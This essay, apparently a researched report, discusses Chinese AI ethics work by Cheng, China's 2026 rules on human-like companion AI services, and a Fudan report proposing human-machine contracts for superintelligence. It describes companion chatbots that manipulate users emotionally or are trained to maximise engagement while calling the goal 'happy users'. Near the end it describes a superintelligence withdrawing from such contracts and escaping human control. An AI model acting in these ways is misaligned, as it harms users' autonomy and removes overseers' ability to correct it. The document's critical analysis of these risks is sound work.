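Before that evidence was available, five Chinese government agencies, led by the Cyberspace Administration, issued interim rules on human-like AI interaction services. The rules were issued on 10 April 2026 and took effect on 15 July, according to a Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa (2026). They cover services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction. They exclude customer service, question answering and work assistants unless these involve such interaction. The rules resemble Cheng's proposals in several ways, but nothing links them to Cheng's papers.

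Providers must set up algorithm audits and ethics reviews, and implement safety measures alongside each function throughout the life of the service. Zhang Wenjia and Cai (2026), in *今起施行，拟人不替代人！创意海报带你读懂AI拟人化新规*, also report that providers may not flatter users to excess, induce emotional dependence at the expense of real relationships, or use emotional manipulation to push people into unreasonable decisions. Controlling users' minds or getting them hooked may not be a goal of the service. Minors may not have virtual partners or relatives. Services with a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users must send a safety assessment to the provincial regulator.

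This is close to Cheng's review of the whole process, except that the rules name the provider as the party that must act. Chen Zihan (2026), in *从拟人化互动服务管理看人工智能治理中的规范延展*, describes the change as a move from regulating content to regulating relationships, because messages that are each acceptable can add up to emotional manipulation. The chatbot that says it will be lonely is a good example, since a censor would not object to any single goodnight message.

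Cheng's definition of persuasive technology covers more than the rules do. It includes the chatbots that sold e-books and argued about policy, which probably fall outside the rules because neither offered continuing emotional companionship. The experiments found large effects in both settings.

Some of the protections would also have no effect on the imaginary companion. The rules require a reminder after every two hours of continuous use, so a user who talks for 50 minutes an evening would never see one. Yao Rong, an education professor whom Zhong quotes, says that pop-up reminders do not prove that a platform has done its duty, and that regulators should look at whether the design encourages dependence. The rules are less clear about the larger company that supplied the model. Dong and Wang (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticise the rules for not defining well enough whom they regulate,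 and propose separate duties for direct and indirect providers, which would answer part of the question Cheng leaves open.

Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* that separate trial measures of 2026 on AI ethics turn general principles into procedures that officials can check. But Ma Jie argues in *Research on Adaptive Mechanisms of Ethical Review of Science and Technology* that review systems tend to stand still while the technology changes, and wants reviewers to keep revising their judgements and principles in light of each other. A chatbot that learns new behaviour after release needs that kind of review, and its reviewers need to see what the company trained it to maximise. The company could truthfully say that its goal was happy users, and reviewers could only discover from the training target that it had measured happiness by how long users stayed.

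## Work, human nature and the governance of AI

People reviewing an AI product need some idea of what counts as harming its users. Cheng's broader papers argue that AI is making such harm harder to define because it unsettles ideas such as freedom, success and the boundary of the body.

### What intelligent machines change about work

Cheng's January 2024 paper, *A Deep Inquest into Human Nature*, starts from three features of intelligent machines: autonomy, adaptability and interactivity. The philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders used the same three in 2004 to define an artificial agent. In their definition, a system is interactive if it and its surroundings act on each other, autonomous if it can change its own state without an outside trigger, and adaptable if its interactions can change the rules by which it changes state. A power loom repeats one motion until somebody changes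 the settings, whereas a software agent that handles refunds can read customers' messages, start tasks by itself and change how it answers as complaints come in.

Cheng holds that these features have greatly changed the forms of human work and exceeded the limits of existing institutions and ethical norms. The abstract gives no example, but employment law is one. It treats people as employees, who have duties and can lose their jobs, and everything else as equipment. The refund agent does an employee's job without being an employee, so when it wrongly turns a customer away, someone has to work out whose decision it was.

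Cheng then asks how people should now understand freedom, labour and success. Many people measure success by what they produce, a measure that becomes pointless if a machine produces more and better work. Chess is a partial counterexample. A computer beat the world champion in 1997, yet people still compete and still admire champions, because they care which human wins. Accountants cannot rely on that interest, since their clients only want correct accounts. The effect on freedom is also ambiguous, because a machine may relieve a clerk of dull tasks but also take away the wage that paid for everything the clerk enjoyed.

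Studies of employment give mixed evidence on how far work has changed. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, found a 13% relative decline in employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI. By contrast, Humlum and Vestergaard's Danish study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), found that AI chatbots had no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours in any of the 11 occupations it examined.

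Neither study settles Cheng's claim, which is about the form of work rather than the amount. An office can keep all its staff and still change what each of them does. But if Dreyfus was right that people become experts only through years of involved practice, the decline among young workers would matter more than its size suggests, because firms that stop hiring beginners would later run short of experts.

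### Where the body ends

The same paper turns from work to what Cheng calls the technologization of body and mind, the growing role of technical devices in human bodies and mental life. Cheng's classification is rough because it places brain-computer interfaces under the body, though they can change how a person communicates, and wearable devices under the mind, though most of them measure the body.

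Cheng describes the questions about freedom, labour and success as conceptual, and the questions that these technologies raise as practical. The practical ones concern the boundary of the body, mental pleasure, dignity, self-realisation and the meaning of life. At least the question about the boundary of the body is conceptual as well. Suppose a company stops supporting the software in a patient's brain implant, and the implant fails. If the implant is a product, the patient has a consumer complaint, but if it has become part of the patient's body, the company has injured the patient. A court would need to decide which it is before it could treat the patient fairly. This case supports Cheng's view that AI and related technologies are outrunning old concepts better than anything about work does.

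In this paper, Cheng proposes balancing technological development with the protection of human values, and the usefulness of a technology with the social responsibilities that come with it. Cheng also wants society to build a 人文环境 (humanistic environment) that helps people grow in body and mind and find more meaning in life. "Balance" gives little guidance in a hard case. For example, a reviewer could approve or reject an implant that restores a paralysed person's speech but sends neural data to its maker, depending on how much weight the reviewer gives to privacy.

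### Sharing, privacy and responsibility for belief

In *Ethical Challenges and Risks Caused by the Intelligence Revolution*, Cheng (2024) moves from human nature to ethics and claims that digital life has fostered a "consciousness of sharing" that overturns the assumptions of an economic ethics built on ownership. The claim has some merit, because much of the moral case for ownership rests on scarcity, and files are not scarce. Copying a neighbour's file, unlike taking their bicycle, leaves them with the original.

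"Overturned" is too strong, though, because users can share a service while a few companies own what it provides. People who stream films own fewer discs than their parents did, but the studios still own the films.

The question becomes sharper when a worker's skill is what is shared. *AI时代如何守护人类尊严* (第一财经 [Yicai], 2026) reports that Zhang Rongnan, a philosopher at East China Normal University, counts the extraction and copying of people's distinctive work experience among three ways in which AI damages dignity. For example, a translation agency might train a model on ten years of its translators' corrections and then need fewer translators. Someone applying an ethics of sharing could praise the agency for making private skill widely available, or could require it to share the profits. Zhang takes the firmer position that companies need fresh consent before they use people's private data to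 train models or make money. Cheng's idea needs a similar rule about who has to share what, and with whom.

Cheng also argues that technology blurs the line between private and public space. A teenager who confides in a chatbot alone at home is also sending text to a company's servers. Being at home no longer keeps the secret private, but the teenager still has a reason to want control over who learns it. Zhang would protect that control by requiring specific consent that people can withdraw, a physical way to disconnect, and basic functions for users who refuse to share private data.

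The most interesting addition is cognitive responsibility, or responsibility for how beliefs are formed and spread. Philosophers usually separate the question of whether evidence supports a belief from the question of whether an action is right. Cheng thinks technology has turned cognitive practices into ethical ones, so that accountability now connects epistemology, ethics and ontology (the study of what kinds of things exist). Ontology presumably matters here because people have to know what sort of thing holds a belief before they can hold that thing responsible. This makes Cheng's human-machine hybrid cognitive subject a difficult case.

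Philosophers linked belief and ethics long before AI. In 1877 William Clifford described a shipowner who convinces himself that an old ship is safe and sends its passengers to their deaths. Clifford blamed him for the belief as well as for the voyage. Wu (2024), in *Challenges of the Intelligent Information Society for Collective Responsibility*, cites two more recent precedents, Lorraine Code's 1987 book on epistemic responsibility and Boyd Millar's 2021 paper on shared epistemic responsibility.

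AI changes how many people help form a belief. Clifford's shipowner could have had the ship inspected, but a chatbot user may meet dozens of claims in one conversation and cannot check them all. The developer can test the model on thousands of questions before release. It would be fair to give the developer most of the responsibility and still expect the user to check a medical claim before sending it to a sick friend. Cheng's abstract does not divide this responsibility between them, and the idea of active responsibility has the same difficulty.

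### Leisure labour and the "second process"

Cheng concludes that ethics needs a new framework based on the relational self, the consciousness of sharing, leisure labour and the subversion of opposed pairs of concepts.

On a relational view of the self, relationships make people who they are. Confucian philosophers have long described people as parents, children and friends, and feminist philosophers have developed relational accounts of autonomy. Cheng's version seems to include relations with technology, since according to the abstract, people's actions, perceptions, intentions and morality are now intertwined with it.

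The earlier paper *Reshaping the Concept of Leisure and the Concept of Labor* (Cheng, 2021) gives the fullest account of leisure labour, meaning work that people choose because it makes life enjoyable and helps them discover what their lives are for. Cheng, then the Institute's deputy director, wrote that the division between leisure and labour is an alienated idea and that leisure should become a new realm of labour. Cheng expects intelligent machines to supply the material conditions for this. "Alienated" is Marx's term, and leisure labour is close to the work he expected in a communist society, which people would want to do for its own sake.

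Others in China hold related views. In *An Exploration of the Connotations and Value of Leisure Ethics*, Liu and Zhang see leisure and ethics as two ways of asking how to live well. According to The Paper, Wang Zhan, who appeared with Cheng's colleague Ji Haiqing at the Shanghai Book Fair, said that ultimate happiness lies in doing original work that one likes and that contributes to society.

However, machines can produce goods without providing people with an income. A clerk who loses a job to software has more leisure but no pay, and Cheng's abstracts do not discuss how to distribute what the machines produce. AI may also take over work that people enjoy. If it is better at skills that people have described at length in writing, it could do much of the designing and composing and leave people the cleaning.

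Cheng says that all this opens a "second process" in which human beings become human. Cheng doesn't identify the first in any of the abstracts, but Engels is a likely source for the idea. In *Dialectics of Nature*, the manuscripts that gave Cheng's field its Chinese name, he argued that labour had turned apes into humans. He also thought that production had lifted humans above other animals as a species, and that consciously planned production would one day do so socially. Cheng's 2021 abstract fits this reading, because Cheng describes COVID-19 there as nature's ruthless revenge on industrial development, and Engels had warned that nature takes revenge for every human victory over it.

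In 2021, Cheng argued that the pandemic had opened the second process, which required people to give up materialism and technicism and become independent in mind and self-disciplined in action. By 2024, Cheng attributed the opening to intelligent machines and the technologization of body and mind instead. Since Cheng drew the same conclusion from such different events, it probably rests on an older view of the good life, which may be right but cannot be established by evidence about AI.

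### New ethics or old principles

To justify a new ethics, Cheng has to show that existing principles fail under the changed facts. According to the 2024 abstract, algorithmic persuasion and the technologization of body and mind create difficulties for fairness, justice, autonomy and voluntariness. This could mean that the principles no longer fit the world, or that people now find them harder to live up to, just as faster cars made safe driving harder without making safety an outdated aim. New principles would be needed only in the first case.

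Floridi (2024), in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, sorts the ethical problems of AI into exacerbated, renewed and unprecedented ones, a classification that is useful for checking Cheng's conclusion. Layoffs caused by AI look like an old problem made worse, and privacy in chatbot conversations is an old problem in a new form. The failed brain implant and the hybrid knower are more plausibly unprecedented, and new concepts would help most with these.

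Existing rules have already given workers some protection against layoffs. Tong Shijun (2026) reports in *人工智能时代，是人类尊严的挑战时刻，也是彰显时刻* that a Chinese court ruled in April 2026 that companies may not dismiss employees on the ground that AI has replaced them. Tong takes this from a newspaper article by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and does not give the court's reasons. But courts apply existing law, so the judges did not need a new ethical framework to protect these workers. The ruling is less help to someone who keeps a job that a machine could do better and wonders what the job is for, so Cheng's question about success still applies to that person.

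Zhang Rongnan develops dignity and autonomy into practical requirements. One of Zhang's seven principles requires human review of important decisions in courts, medicine and hiring, and an identifiable person to whom those affected can appeal. Another requires AI to leave people room to practise and judge for themselves, so that their abilities do not decline. A third forbids governments to use care robots as an excuse for cutting human care. These principles are more specific than Cheng's framework, and an official could check whether a hospital or employer was following them.

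Cheng's case is strongest on autonomy. Consent matters because it expresses what a person wants, so it counts for much less when the system asking for it has also shaped those wants. A companion chatbot could shape a lonely user's wants over months of evening conversations. But the objection to such a chatbot is that it interferes with the user's autonomy, and anyone who dropped the principle would lose that objection too. The idea of the relational self is more useful as an addition to autonomy than as a replacement for it, because it draws attention to the relationships in which people form their wants.

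Cheng's rejection of opposed concepts also needs limits. Leisure and labour do overlap when people enjoy their jobs, but concepts can overlap and still be distinct. Zhang wants human-like products to keep reminding users that the products are machines, which requires a distinction between humans and machines. Cheng's own concern with responsibility requires it too, since a company's managers can answer for a harm in ways that its software cannot.

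The change in work therefore does not by itself require a new ethics. Addressing most of its harms requires applying the principles of fairness and autonomy more firmly and deciding how to share the gains.

### Bringing philosophy into technology

In the September 2025 paper on the mutual rebirth of technology and philosophy, Cheng also calls for a revival of 问道, literally "asking about the Way", which the English abstract translates as "fundamental inquiry". Philosophy would help to "install" a value system for the new civilisation. The verb suggests that engineers load finished values into a machine, which fits poorly with Cheng's hope that technology and philosophy will develop together.

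In the implant case, developing together could mean that philosophers talk to patients and find that many experience the device as part of themselves. That finding would give the philosophers evidence about the boundary of the body and the engineers a reason to design the implant to keep working if the company closed. Cheng's abstract includes no such example, and one would make the proposal much easier to judge.

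The 2024 framework is the nearest Cheng comes to saying which values technology should serve, but who should choose those values is still open. Philosophers disagree about sharing, privacy and the self at least as much as other people do, so adding them to a design team would improve the discussion but wouldn't give anyone the authority to settle it.

### Cheng on risk and governance

The harms Cheng names are mostly social and personal. They include manipulation, disrupted work, the loss of a clear private space, threats to dignity and confusion about who is accountable. Elsewhere, Cheng also discusses addiction and the transfer of cognitive power. Most of these harms can happen even when a product works as its makers intended.

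Cheng is much less definite about who should act. Cheng writes that it is "necessary" to establish a new framework and that society "must" balance competing values, but the abstracts of the three papers name no regulator, court or company. Cheng proposes a new ethics, a humanistic environment and philosophical work alongside innovation, as well as whole-process review and active responsibility for persuasive technology. Cheng does not call for a halt to AI, and in the 2021 paper expects it to make better work possible. Ji and Wang were more concrete at the Book Fair, where they called for a system of ethics review, a strict ban on uses of AI that endanger public safety, and open-source cooperation to help developing countries.

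The abstracts do not address superintelligence, loss of control over AI or human extinction. *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a report from Fudan University, also in Shanghai, is mainly about artificial superintelligence (ASI). Cheng is not among its named writers or advisers.

Yang and colleagues reject the common assumptions that AI develops along a continuous path from narrow systems to superintelligence, that people can sort it into levels, and that it is basically a tool. They hold that superintelligence would change the structure of human existence, so they consider laws based on risk categories inadequate. Their example is the European Union's AI Act, whose technical standards for high-risk systems were late. They call the new danger "spherical risk", after the German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk's theory of the spheres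 in which people live together.

They propose contracts between humans and machines. The system would monitor ethical friction in real time, suspend a conflict when one arose, and pass it to people for a decision. It would use a four-valued logic. Such logics usually add "both" and "neither" to "true" and "false", so a machine could record that two duties conflict without choosing between them. An "Ethicist AI" would put the contracts into practice.

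Yang and colleagues, like Cheng, want to get beyond the opposition between human and machine, and they go much further towards an engineering design. They criticise older contracts, which people made out of necessity, because a party that becomes strong enough can withdraw. But their own contract has the same serious weakness, since a superintelligence would be strong enough to withdraw, and calling the contract "positive" does not give the superintelligence a reason to stay.

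The design also relies on people to make the final decision. Cheng's warning about cognitive power concerns much weaker systems, but it applies here too, because human deliberation is a poor safeguard if the people deliberating are used to asking an AI what to think.
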